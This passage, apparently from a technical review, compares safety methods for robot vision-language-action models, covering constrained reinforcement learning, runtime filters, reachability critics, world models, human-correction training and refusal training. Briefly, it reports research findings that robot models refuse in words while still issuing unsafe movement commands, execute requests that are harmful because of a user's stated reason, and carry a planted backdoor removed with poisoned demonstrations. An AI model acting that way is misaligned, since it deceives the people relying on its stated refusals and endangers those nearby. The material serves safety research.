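Rare disasters are also hard to measure during training. SafeVLA ran 32 simulated environments in parallel. If each update of the multiplier used one episode from each environment, a disaster that occurs once in 100 episodes would be missing from 72% of the updates. The measured harm in those updates would be zero, so the multiplier would fall.

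A common alternative measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes. For 100 episodes sorted from the lowest cost $C_{(1)}$ to the highest $C_{(100)}$, the average of the worst 10% is

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.1} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100} C_{(i)}$$

CVaR is 10 for the robot with one disaster and 1 for the robot with steady small harms, so a limit on it would distinguish them.

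Tetteh and Fleming measured this gap for five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, using robots with simple numerical observations rather than VLA models. In one case, the average cost was 19, within the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Across all the algorithms and tasks, the worst tenth averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, although most of these robots also exceeded the budget on average.

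Limiting CVaR instead of the average doesn't always solve the problem. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that two earlier methods with CVaR limits caused fewer violations than methods with average limits. But when Tetteh and Fleming tightened several kinds of constraint, including CVaR constraints, in navigation tasks with many hazards, the robots nearly stopped doing their tasks and the worst episodes were still far over budget. On simulated running and walking tasks, several methods kept the worst episodes within budget while the robots continued to do the task. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference comes from how often a robot is both safe and successful at once.

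SafeVLA limits only the average cost, and Zhang and colleagues leave CVaR to future work. They report that fine-tuning eliminated all episodes with a cost above 10 and cut the highest cost to a thirty-fifth of FLaRe's. This result probably doesn't include the fetching task, where the average alone was about 8. Even if a test of 200 episodes contains no disaster, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. SafeVLA's costs could also miss the worst events entirely. A knife falling on somebody's foot would add at most 1 to the cost, less than a robot pushing against a wall for a few steps would add.

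### The case for a filter instead

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed AEGIS, the runtime safety filter that replaces a proposed action with the nearest safe one. In *VLSA*, they argue against retraining for safety because it takes too much computation, safe recordings from real robots are expensive to collect, and the result is hard to transfer to existing models. They also object that reinforcement learning usually enforces safety only through penalties, so in an unfamiliar scene the robot's safety depends on how well the model generalizes.

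SafeVLA's results support the objection about soft limits, since changes in color or lighting pushed the measured harm over the limit. The objection about computation is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues used eight H100 GPUs for 15 to 25 million simulated steps per task, compared with the 64 GPUs used to train OpenVLA. But the transformer layers they list for SafeVLA are small, and a model with billions of weights would need much more computation per step. The objection about safe recordings doesn't apply to SafeVLA in the same way, because its robot generates its own experience in simulation. However, the method needs a simulator that can detect harm, and the robot has to cause a lot of simulated damage before it learns.

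A filter's hard limit also holds only under certain conditions. AEGIS uses a vision-language model to pick out the most critical obstacle, estimates its shape from depth cameras and encloses it in an ellipsoid. The proof that the robot's gripper won't hit the obstacle assumes that each of these steps is accurate. Hu and colleagues tested the filter in 1,600 episodes of SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to LIBERO tasks. With full control of the arm, π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes without the filter and 68.9% with it. The remaining collisions came mostly from mistakes in perception, and sometimes from parts of the arm that the filter doesn't protect. They didn't compare AEGIS with SafeVLA.

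The main argument for training is that it can change which actions the model chooses in the first place. Suppose the shortest path to a bowl runs past a shelf of billiard balls. A filter intervenes only when the gripper gets close, and the model may return to the same path at the next step. A model trained with safety costs can choose another route from the start. It can also learn to stop when a task can't be done safely, whereas a filter that only adjusts movements lets the robot continue the attempt.

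Correcting actions alone can make a robot fail more often at some tasks. In Hu and colleagues' tests, AEGIS raised π0.5's average success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the robot knocked over fewer things that then got in its way, but success on the Long suite fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. They observed that the filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions rarely seen in training. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem with more varied demonstrations.

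Later methods try to make training depend less on average costs and on trial and error. *ShieldVLA* (2026) learns to recognize when the robot is near an unsafe state, and *SafeDojo* (2026) predicts safety costs with a learned video model.

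## Predicting danger during fine-tuning

Most of the penalties that SafeVLA averages are recorded only after the robot has hit something. *ShieldVLA*, from September 2026, instead estimates whether the robot can still avoid harm from where it is now. *SafeDojo*, from June of that year, lets the robot learn from imagined collisions.

### When braking comes too late

Suppose a robot arm moves straight toward a glass at 0.4 meters per second, and its motors can slow it by at most 2 meters per second every second. Its stopping distance is

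$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{0.4^2}{2\times 2} = 0.04\ \text{m}$$

At 6 cm from the glass, the arm can still stop with 2 cm to spare. At 3 cm, it will hit the glass however hard it brakes. A collision cost is zero in both positions because the arm hasn't touched anything yet.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, distinguishes them. Engineers define a safety margin $\ell(s)$ that is positive in a safe state and negative in a violation. Here it is the distance to the glass, which becomes negative if the gripper pushes past the point where the glass stood. The safety value is the lowest margin the robot will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on:

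$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

The value is $+2$ cm in the first position and $-1$ cm in the second. States with a value of zero or more form the feasible region, from which the robot can stay safe. The region ends 4 cm from the glass at this speed and 1 cm from it at half that speed. Because the value is a minimum, not a sum, careful behavior at other moments can't make up for one collision.

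Nobody can calculate this value exactly for a robot that sees through cameras. ShieldVLA learns an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, using the recursion

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]\Big\}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is usually 0.99. If the arm brakes from 3 cm and we check it every 0.1 seconds, its margins are 3, 0 and −1, and then it stands still. Working backward, the last state has a value of −1. The one before has $0.01\times 0 + 0.99\times(-1) = -0.99$, and the first has $0.01\times 3 + 0.99\times(-0.99) = -0.95$. The value is therefore clearly negative while the gripper is still 3 cm away.

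The factor $\gamma$ helps the learning converge, but it makes distant dangers look safe. Suppose the margin stays at 3 until an unavoidable collision takes it to −1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is positive if the collision is at least 29 steps away. With $\gamma = 0.95$, which the researchers used for a wheeled robot, six steps (0.6 seconds) are enough. The recursion also averages over possible next states, so it can hide a rare accident much as an average cost does. The researchers describe their safety claims as empirical, not formal.

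### How ShieldVLA trains a model

The recursion needs a margin at every step, but a camera image doesn't include one. ShieldVLA therefore has a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, score each image from 0 to 1 on a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The table shows the rubric for the wheeled robot, with invented scores for one image.

| Criterion | Question | Weight | Example score |
|---|---|---|---|
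| Proximity | How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 | 0.6 |
| Heading | Is the robot moving toward it? | 4 | 0.6 |
| Contact | Are they touching, or about to? | 5 | 0.3 |
| Occlusion | Is part of the obstacle hidden? | 2 | 0.0 |
| Clearance | How little room is left to maneuver? | 3 | 0.3 |

The weighted sum $\rho$ is 7.8 out of 19. ShieldVLA converts it into a margin, $\hat\ell = -(a\rho + b)$, and fits $a$ and $b$ to one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. Every image from an unsafe episode counts as unsafe, even one taken long before the accident.

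A separate network, the safety critic, then learns $Q$ from these margins. It trains on stored experience, so it can revisit rare unsafe moments. For robots with continuous actions, the critic's training uses the next action of the current policy instead of the best possible one. In those cases, the critic estimates whether this particular policy will avoid harm, and a clumsy policy can make an escapable situation look hopeless. (The printed formula also multiplies the margin at the end of an episode by $1-\gamma$. A collision that ends the episode would then count for about 1% of its severity, although the text says that it counts in full.)

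Finally, a gate decides which loss the model trains on:

$$L(\theta) = \begin{cases} L_{\text{reward}}(\theta) & \text{if } Q(o,\bar a) > \delta\\[2pt] -\beta\, Q(o,\bar a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $o$ is the camera image, $\bar a$ is the policy's average action and $\delta$ is a small buffer. When the arm is 6 cm from the glass, the policy trains only to complete its task. At 3 cm, it trains only to choose actions with a higher safety value. SafeVLA's multiplier, by contrast, trades reward against cost in every state. ShieldVLA still uses an average-cost budget to adjust $\beta$, but $\beta$ affects only the states that the critic rates as dangerous. The finished policy runs without the scoring model or the critic.

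### What ShieldVLA gains

The researchers ran 200 episodes in each of five simulated environments. Dubins-VL is a simple car seen from above, steered by a small network rather than a full VLA model. TurtleBot-Nav uses a wheeled robot, and the two household tasks come from SafeVLA's benchmark. In Franka-Reach, an arm controlled by OpenVLA-OFT reaches past a cylinder. An episode counts as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without a violation.

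| Environment | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 | 51% |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 | 53% |
| Household navigation | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 | 21% |
| Household fetching | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 | 39% |
| Franka-Reach | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 | 74% |

Success rose by an average of 13 percentage points. *ShieldVLA* reports an average cost reduction of 57%, but the five reductions in the table average about 47%, and the total cost falls by 55%. The improvement is substantial by any of these measures, but the robots completed only about half of their tasks safely, and two exceeded the cost budgets set for training. TurtleBot-Nav's cost was 6.9 against a budget of 3, and Franka-Reach's was 3.5 against 2. TurtleBot's test episodes could last four times as long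 as its training episodes, which may explain part of its excess.

To test the gate on TurtleBot-Nav, the researchers kept the critic but used it as an ordinary penalty with a multiplier. Success was 33% and cost was 7.8, compared with 54% and 6.9 with the gate. They attribute the improvement over SafeVLA to the gate, but the version without it had already cut SafeVLA's cost from 14.6 to 7.8. Most of the safety gain therefore seems to come from the critic and its scores, and the gate mainly improved success.

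The buffer $\delta$ also matters. On Dubins-VL, raising it from 0 to 0.05 cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.82 and slightly improved success. At 0.15, the cost was 0.08. This trend is hard to reconcile with the main result, where the cost was 1.30 with a stricter buffer of 0.2.

### When the scoring model is wrong

The rubric scores are poor at identifying danger. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous image gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. On 160 selected TurtleBot images, the scoring model reached 0.608 for difficult cases before contact, and only after a larger model had proposed two additional criteria. For household navigation, its AUC was 0.548. That is probably too low, because the labels count harmless early images from unsafe episodes as dangerous. The published household prompt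 may also lower the AUC, because it includes a statement that the simulator has detected a violation, even though the model has to score every image.

A scoring model with 2 billion parameters did even worse, with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.55 on the TurtleBot images. Yet the policy trained with it performed almost as well, with 56% success and a cost of 7.59, compared with 54% and 6.90 for the policy trained with the larger scoring model. Accurate scores for individual images therefore can't explain much of ShieldVLA's benefit.

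Another test replaced the rubric scores with a simple collision signal from the simulator:

| Environment | Success, collision signal | Success, rubric | Cost, collision signal | Cost, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot-Nav | 31% | 54% | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 65% | 68% | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 60% | 49% | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach | 25% | 45% | 1.20 | 3.50 |

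The collision signal made two of the robots much safer but less successful. The researchers suspect that it closes the gate too early because it doesn't indicate how close the robot is to a collision. On household fetching, it increased both success and harm. The rubric therefore changes the balance between safety and success rather than improving both.

A false alarm closes the gate in a safe state, so the model isn't trained to complete its task there. Because the recursion takes a minimum, one false alarm can also lower the value of the states leading up to it. A missed danger leaves the gate open, so the model trains only for reward. If the scoring model consistently fails to detect transparent glasses, and the critic learns from its scores, raising $\beta$ won't help because $\beta$ has no effect when the gate is open. SafeVLA's cost comes from the simulator and would still penalize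 a collision with the glasses.

ShieldVLA coped well with changed colors and lighting. With both changes, its household fetching cost rose from 5.5 to 7.2, while SafeVLA's rose from 9.0 to 12.7. The researchers attribute this to the gate closing earlier when the critic is uncertain. That can't be the reason if the finished robot runs without a gate. An appendix lists a gate threshold for some of the TurtleBot tests, so it is unclear whether those tests used the critic as a runtime filter.

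### SafeDojo: practicing in predicted video

ShieldVLA's robot still has to collide with things in a simulator while it learns. *SafeDojo* replaces most of this practice with a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will see after an action. *SafeDojo* adapts a video generator with 14 billion parameters, using 1,500 recorded attempts for each suite of SafeLIBERO, the version of LIBERO with obstacles. Half of the attempts included a collision.

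Training then works as follows:

1. Starting from a real image and an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT proposes a chunk of eight actions.
2. A small safety network estimates the probability of contact at each of the eight steps from the proposed actions and the world model's current state.
3. The world model generates the next eight images, and a classifier estimates whether each one shows a completed task.
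4. OpenVLA-OFT chooses its next chunk based on the generated images, and the process repeats until the imagined attempt ends.
5. After 16 attempts from the same start, training makes the actions from the better attempts more likely.

Each attempt's reward is its average success score. Its cost is the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities, which prevents a brief danger from disappearing in a long attempt. If the probability is 0.9 for 16 steps and 0.01 for the other 224, the ordinary average is 0.07, but SafeDojo's cost is 0.9. SafeDojo then standardizes rewards and costs within the group of 16 attempts and combines them:

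$$\hat A_i = \hat A_i^{r} - \eta\,\hat A_i^{c}$$

The multiplier $\eta$ works much as it does in SafeVLA, with a limit of 0.2 on the average predicted cost. SafeDojo predicts whether the proposed actions will cause contact. Unlike reachability, it doesn't estimate whether another action could still prevent the contact.

### What SafeDojo gains

SafeLIBERO's Level I puts obstacles near the target object, while Level II puts them farther away but in the robot's path. SafeDojo's training did not include Level II. All methods in the table start from the same OpenVLA-OFT model, fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations. Safe success means completing the task without a collision. The collision-free columns average the rates reported for 16 tasks. All figures are percentages.

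| Method | Level I: collision-free | Level I: success | Level I: safe success | Level II: collision-free | Level II: success | Level II: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 63.9 | 52.1 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 52.1 | 43.4 |
| AEGIS (runtime filter) | 81.5 | 32.4 | 28.5 | 88.5 | 33.1 | 30.5 |
| SafeVLA's method | 71.3 | 54.3 | 45.0 | 75.9 | 56.5 | 49.5 |
| SafeDojo | 72.8 | 64.5 | 53.3 | 73.8 | 57.0 | 49.6 |

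SafeDojo's safe success rate on Level I is 8.25 points higher than SafeVLA's, but SafeDojo avoids collisions only slightly more often, so most of the gain comes from completing more tasks. On Level II, the two have almost the same safe success rate, and SafeDojo collides slightly more often. The comparison may also favor SafeDojo because it used a separate model for each task, while SafeVLA's method seems to have used one for each suite.

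SafeDojo's clearer advantage is that it needs fewer collisions. It used 750 unsafe attempts per suite, while SafeVLA's method used 4,282 to train one model for the Spatial suite. Avoiding collisions this way takes a lot of computation, since policy training alone used 32 GPUs.

SafeDojo also has better evidence from real robots than SafeVLA or ShieldVLA. The tests used Franka arms with a box in their path, and each method had ten trials on each of five tasks. SafeDojo completed 70% of its trials safely, compared with 36% for SafeVLA's method and 10% for OpenVLA-OFT. With 50 trials per method, these gaps are too large to be due to chance. The real-robot training data consisted of 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so all the information about collisions came from simulation.

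### How prediction errors affect SafeDojo

The world model uses its own generated images as input for the next prediction, so small mistakes can accumulate. Its developers froze the input images in 5% of the training samples to make the model more tolerant of flawed input.

The developers also tested whether the success and safety estimates should use the world model's predictions for the chunk being evaluated. On one Spatial task, the default version, which uses the current imagined state and the proposed actions, succeeded safely in 48% of attempts. Using only the predicted future lowered this to 36%. Using both raised it to 50%, but the robot took longer and completed slightly fewer tasks overall. The developers suspect that prediction errors cancel much of the benefit of looking ahead. If each version had 50 attempts, as in the main tests, the difference between 48% and 50% is a single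 attempt.

Prediction errors have more time to build up in longer tasks. On the Long suite, where an imagined attempt can last 512 steps, SafeDojo's safe success on Level I was 34.0%, the same as before reinforcement learning. The safety network was also least accurate there, with an AUC of 0.913 compared with 0.970 on Spatial. This fits the explanation that prediction errors limit SafeDojo, although the other methods also did badly on these tasks.

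A robot's predicted cost can also stay within the safety limit while the robot still causes collisions. At one selected checkpoint, the average predicted cost was 0.101, below the limit of 0.2. On what appears to be the same task, the robot collided in 28% of its test episodes. The developers say that meeting the limit on predicted cost doesn't establish that the robot will meet a limit on actual harm. The safety network also learns only whether contact occurred, so a light touch and a violent impact receive the same label.

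### Safety gains without anticipation

A method can reduce collisions without predicting them. Tetteh and Fleming tested this with simulated cars in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (September 2026). They used CLIP to compare each image with written descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". Scores for desirable descriptions added a bonus to the reward. Scores for undesirable ones, averaged over 20,000 training steps, affected the Lagrange multiplier.

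With the CLIP scores, the share of episodes with costs above four times the budget fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in heavy traffic on large maps. It rose from 14.0% to 32.7% on the easiest maps and showed no clear change in two other environments. Part of the improvement in heavy traffic may come from cars driving less. There, 28.6% of episodes had no cost but hardly any reward, compared with 5.2% without the scores.

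Tetteh and Fleming then took 360 episodes from a racing simulator and removed every step at which the car was already touching something. They tested whether CLIP scores were higher at the remaining steps that were followed by contact within 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. All 96 AUC values were between 0.149 and 0.497, so the scores tended to be lower before contact. The number of steps since the start of the episode, which contains no visual information, had AUCs of 0.512 to 0.614, so it predicted contact better than a high CLIP score did.

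Averaging over 20,000 steps would have erased the timing of even a perfect warning. The CLIP term also barely affected the multiplier, changing it by at most 0.00036 in any run, so it can't have produced the safety gain in heavy traffic. Tetteh and Fleming measured warning times only in the racing simulator, where no car completed any stage of the route. They did not test whether the scores predicted collisions in the traffic simulator, where the safety gain occurred.

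These results give reason to doubt ShieldVLA's rubric scores as early warnings, since the scores also come from a general vision-language model and perform only slightly better than chance. The results don't rule out that ShieldVLA's critic can predict danger. In the glass example, the recursion turns a low margin at contact into a negative value at 3 cm, so the score only has to be right when the collision happens. The collision-signal experiment supports this, because a critic trained without advance warnings still reduced harm. *ShieldVLA* also includes a map in which the critic's feasible region shrinks near obstacles. A stronger test would remove the contact steps, as Tetteh and Fleming did, and measure how well the critic predicts what follows, but *ShieldVLA* doesn't report one.

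SafeDojo's safety network differs more from CLIP because it trains on recorded contacts and receives the proposed actions. Its AUC of 0.91 to 0.97 is far higher, but *SafeDojo* doesn't report a separate figure for steps before contact. Collisions in its tests often last many steps, and predicting that a contact will continue is much easier than predicting a new one. SafeDojo also combines the step-by-step probabilities into one penalty per attempt, which applies equally to every action, including those after the collision. The policy has to learn which action caused the collision by comparing many attempts.

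## Learning from corrections and learning to refuse

A person who watches the robot and takes over the controls gives more precise information than SafeDojo's single penalty per attempt. The takeover shows roughly when the robot went wrong, and the person's next movements show what it should have done.

### How a takeover becomes training data

Like Hi-ORS, action preference optimization (APO, also called HAPO) learns from human takeovers, but it trains the model to avoid the mistake that came before the correction. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) start with an OpenVLA model fine-tuned on demonstrations. The robot then attempts its task under supervision, and APO labels the robot's last ten actions before each takeover as undesirable. It labels the robot's other actions, the operator's corrections and the original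 demonstrations as desirable.

Many preference methods for language models compare a good and a bad answer to the same question. A robot can't easily supply such pairs, because it can't return to the moment before it knocked over a cup. APO therefore builds on KTO, which only requires a label of good or bad for each output.

APO measures how training has changed the probability of a recorded action $a$, given the observation $o$:

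$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)}$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the current training round. Training then minimizes $L = -\mathbb{E}[v]$, where

$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(r - z_0) & \text{if the action is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0 - r) & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

As in StableVLA, $\sigma$ gives a number between 0 and 1, and $z_0$ measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference policy.

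Suppose $z_0$ is 0.1 and the probability of a correction has risen from 0.2 to 0.3. Then $r$ is 0.41 and $\sigma$ gives 0.58. If the probability of a failed action has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, $r$ is −0.69 and $\sigma$ gives 0.69. Both values of $\sigma$ started at 0.5. Because $\sigma$ levels off near 1, APO gains less and less from making a failed action rarer. Simple gradient ascent has no such limit, which is one reason it damages other behavior.

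The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for a peculiarity of action tokens. To a language model, the neighboring bin is as wrong as one at the far end of the range, although the arm would move almost correctly. APO converts the model's prediction back into numbers and measures its distance $l_i$ from the recorded action. It divides this by the total for the training batch to get $w_i$, and sets

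$$\lambda_D = 1 - e^{-\beta_D w_i}, \qquad \lambda_U = e^{-\beta_U w_i}$$

where the $\beta$ values control how strongly the distance matters. A correction gets a high weight if the model would still do something very different. A failed action gets a high weight if the model would still do nearly the same thing.

### What APO gains

Xia and colleagues tested APO on four simulated RoboMimic tasks, with 50 recorded attempts per task for the preference training. They also trained a real arm to fit a square block onto a stick, using 100 demonstrations and 20 attempts with human intervention. The table shows success rates in percent.

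| Method | Simulation | Real arm, normal | Stick moved | Background changed | Stick's color changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 40.5 | 65 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Behavior cloning with corrections added | 39.0 | 65 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| APO | 48.0 | 85 | 55 | 30 | 55 |

Adding the corrections to the behavior cloning data didn't help. On the real arm, APO averaged 56% over the four conditions, compared with 31% for the original policy. With 80 trials per method, that gain is too large to be due to chance. The gain in simulation is less certain. KTO without APO's weights averaged 44.5% (the paper reports 43.5%, but its four task results average 44.5%), and most of APO's lead over it comes from one coffee-making task.

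APO also preserved earlier skills better than behavior cloning did. Training on changed versions of three simulated tasks lowered success on the original versions from 39.3% to 30.7% with behavior cloning, but raised it to 45.3% with APO. On π0-FAST, APO raised average success on two tasks from 66% to 75%. Xia and colleagues did not test models that use regression or flow matching, which don't provide the token probabilities that APO needs.

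None of these figures measures collisions or damage. Whether APO makes a robot safer depends on why people intervene. If operators take over whenever the gripper approaches someone's hand, the labels contain information about safety, but if they step in only when the task is about to fail, APO trains the robot to finish tasks.

### When a takeover label is wrong

Xia and colleagues recorded their real demonstrations at 20 actions per second, so ten steps last half a second. Suppose the robot grips a cup badly, and the operator intervenes 1.5 seconds later, when the cup starts to slip. During the last ten actions before the intervention, the arm carries the cup steadily, but APO marks these actions as undesirable. The bad grip comes before this window, so APO treats it as desirable. A longer window would include the grip, but also more harmless actions.

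People also take over when nothing is wrong, for example because the robot looks like it might hit something. APO treats every operator action as desirable, even a clumsy one.

A correctly timed takeover can still be ambiguous. If somebody steers a full cup around a laptop, they may want the robot to keep liquids away from electronics, or to leave more room around any object. *OopsieRecover* (2026) uses a vision-language model to propose explanations based on the scene, the robot's movements, the correction and the person's comment. It then checks each explanation against all the recorded interventions and looks for one that is neither too narrow nor too permissive.

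*BEE* (2026) deals with corrections that are precise in some directions and loose in others. When people correct a robot holding a peg above a hole, they may agree closely on the peg's sideways position but choose different heights. BEE learns to predict the correction and its variance along each dimension of the action, then constrains the policy along each dimension in inverse proportion to that variance. If corrections typically vary by 1 mm sideways and 5 mm vertically, the sideways constraint is 25 times as strong. BEE's average success rate was 91.2%, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods, but these figures too measure task success.

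### Refusing in words and moving anyway

Corrections improve how a robot does a task, but there are some tasks it should not start. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests in words, but that training may not stop a robot from acting on them.

*BadRobot* (2024) gives reason to doubt this. It studied robots in which a language model writes a reply and also picks movement commands from a fixed list. The model could give a safe reply and still issue commands that violated safety constraints. *BadRobot* attributes this partly to safety training data that contains much more ordinary language than code-like commands. It also argues that language models understand sentences better than they understand commands.

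These systems were planners rather than VLA models, but a VLA model could have the same problem. If engineers train it on refusal text $y$ for an instruction $l$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid o, l)$$

This loss doesn't measure actions, so it is just as low for a model that apologizes and then moves the robot. Training on it may still change the robot's movements if words and actions share weights. In π0, however, the action expert has its own weights, and a loss on the text alone wouldn't train them. Engineers therefore also need to specify what the arm should do during a refusal, or connect the refusal to the controls.

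*RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines a vision-language model with a separate movement policy. The language model ends its reply with one of two special markers. One signals the movement policy to act, and the other rejects the instruction.

### Training on instructions that can't be carried out

Song and colleagues built 14,412 defective instructions for the simulated CALVIN benchmark. A program made most of them by replacing words in real instructions, for example changing "push the blue block" into a request to push an orange block that wasn't there. GPT-4o wrote the nonsensical and dangerous ones. The training set pairs these instructions with a refusal and the reject marker.

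Their headline result is a success rate 14.5% higher than other methods achieve. This rate doesn't measure refusals, because each test begins with a defective instruction and continues with valid ones, and only the valid ones are counted. The test set also contains just 25 dangerous instructions, so a model that rejected all of them could still fail to reject about one in ten dangerous instructions in general.

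In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a model called IVA to detect false requests, meaning requests that involve absent objects. If a false request is plausible, such as closing a safe when the scene contains only a jar, IVA should say that it sees no safe and ask whether the user means the jar. If the request is absurd, such as opening "the top elephant", IVA should end the interaction. Training used 800 episodes per task. About 65% of episodes contained plausible false requests, inserted at a tenth of their steps, and about 20% contained absurd ones.

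In tests on nine simulated tasks, IVA detected all the plausible false requests. It detected 97.8% of the absurd ones according to the paper's text, but the results for individual tasks average 95.6%. The model IVA was based on detected none.

Wrongful refusals are harder to judge because Hsieh and colleagues count them as failures, together with clumsy attempts. IVA probably didn't refuse valid requests often, since it completed 42.7% of valid tasks, compared with 38.7% for the original model. The tests also executed IVA's movements only if its reply accepted the instruction, so they couldn't show whether the model would have refused in words while producing unsafe movements.

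*Leap-VLA* (2026) trains the action directly, teaching the model not to move when an instruction names an object missing from the scene. It pairs scenes from LIBERO-Goal with instructions from other suites and keeps a pair if at least one object in the instruction is absent. This needs no new recordings, because the simulator already lists the objects in each scene.

### Holding still without understanding why

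In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on LIBERO-Goal with an empty instruction. Every model moved the arm in all 200 episodes. Five completed an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. Ordinary demonstrations always pair an instruction with movement, so the models' training data contained no examples of waiting.

Jang and colleagues then fine-tuned NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 on 200 demonstrations. For 15% of the training samples, they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a vague sentence or random letters, and set the target to holding still. They repeated the training with three random seeds. In 1,800 tests with empty, vague or nonsense instructions, the trained models never completed a task, whereas a model trained without the replacements completed one in more than 60% of tests. Success on valid instructions was 91.5%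 to 95.0%, compared with 92.5% without the replacements, so there is no sign that the models often refused valid tasks.

The robot's arm still drifted. Jang and colleagues count a robot as still if it touches nothing and its arm stays within 5 cm of the start. Of two versions that differed only in random seed, one stayed still in at least 87.5% of episodes for every type of input, while the other did so in only 1% to 57%, depending on the input.

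A more serious failure occurred when the instruction named an absent object. All three versions moved in every episode and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of them. The model had learned to recognize empty or meaningless instructions, but not to check an instruction against the scene. IVA did much better on instructions naming absent objects after training on examples of them, although its test requests closely resembled its training requests.

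Methods that don't change the model also had problems. Adding a sentence to the instruction that told the robot not to move without a task never kept any of the six models still. A runtime gate compared the model's first planned movement with the one it planned for an empty instruction, and held the arm still if the two were nearly the same. For five models, the gate stopped at least 96% of episodes with empty, vague or nonsense instructions and wrongly blocked at most 5% of those with valid ones. For π0.5, it wrongly blocked 22% of episodes with valid instructions and let through 34% of those with nonsense instructions.

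Robots also need to decline some requests that are not impossible. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark for robots that should sometimes decline, includes contradictory instructions and requests that need information the robot lacks, such as "Hand me my favorite drink". A dangerous instruction may be consistent, complete and possible to carry out. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) describes earlier tests in which VLA models carried out both the safe and the unsafe version of the same movement. It studies requests that are harmful only because of the reason the user states. According to Jang and colleagues, π0.5 completed such requests no matter how explicitly the user stated the reason.

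### Stopping halfway through a task

A task can also become inappropriate after it has started. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) tests what models do when something the task depends on changes during execution. The models may continue toward the original goal, and explicitly telling them to check whether the task still makes sense doesn't reliably help.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, found a similar weakness in models trained to avoid a particular task. They let the original OpenVLA-OFT model start the task and then switched control to the retrained one. Some retrained models never turned on a stove when they were in control from the beginning, but did so almost every time when they took over partway through. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding.

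Their method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), changes the actions in every step of the forbidden task's demonstrations. The arm should stay where it is, and the gripper should keep its current command, so an object in the gripper stays there. The model trains on these targets together with the original actions for the tasks it should keep:

$$L = L_{\text{fallback}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

Each term is the average absolute difference between the predicted and target actions. OpenVLA-OFT rescales each number in an action to run from −1 to 1, so the target for "no movement" isn't simply zero. If a movement normally ranges from −0.6 to 0.9, standing still corresponds to −0.2 after rescaling. A target of 0 would train the model to move the arm by 0.15 at every step.

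The table shows the percentage of episodes with each outcome after the switch, averaged over three LIBERO suites. "Refusal training" teaches the arm to return to its starting position. Saturated commands are those that reach the controller's limits.

| Method | Forbidden task completed | Drops and other incidents | Saturated commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.7 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 12.2 | 16.3 | 100.0 |
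| VLA-Forget, adapted | 30.9 | 20.3 | 53.6 |
| Refusal training | 11.6 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| SAFI | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

SAFI kept most of the robot's other skills. Success on permitted tasks fell from 99.2% to 96.9% on the Spatial suite and from 94.2% to 93.1% on Object. Without the second term in the loss, success fell to zero on both. SAFI also reduced a planted backdoor's success rate from 87.5% to zero, but this required the poisoned demonstrations.

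These results cover only tasks for which stopping is safe. Before training, Liu and colleagues checked that a scripted hold prevented both the forbidden task and any incident, and they excluded tasks that failed this check. A robot that has tilted a full kettle, for example, has to set it upright rather than stop. All the tests were in simulation and used one random seed, and the choice of seed made a large difference in Jang and colleagues' experiment. SAFI also requires developers to specify the forbidden task in advance, and it doesn't teach the model to recognize danger.

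### Does robot training erode earlier safety training?

If a VLA model starts from a language model that refuses harmful requests, robot training might weaken that behavior. Song and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on robot actions often makes a model forget much of its language ability. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* cites evidence that robot training erodes knowledge inherited from the vision-language model, but notes that researchers know less about whether the trained model still recognizes harmful intent.

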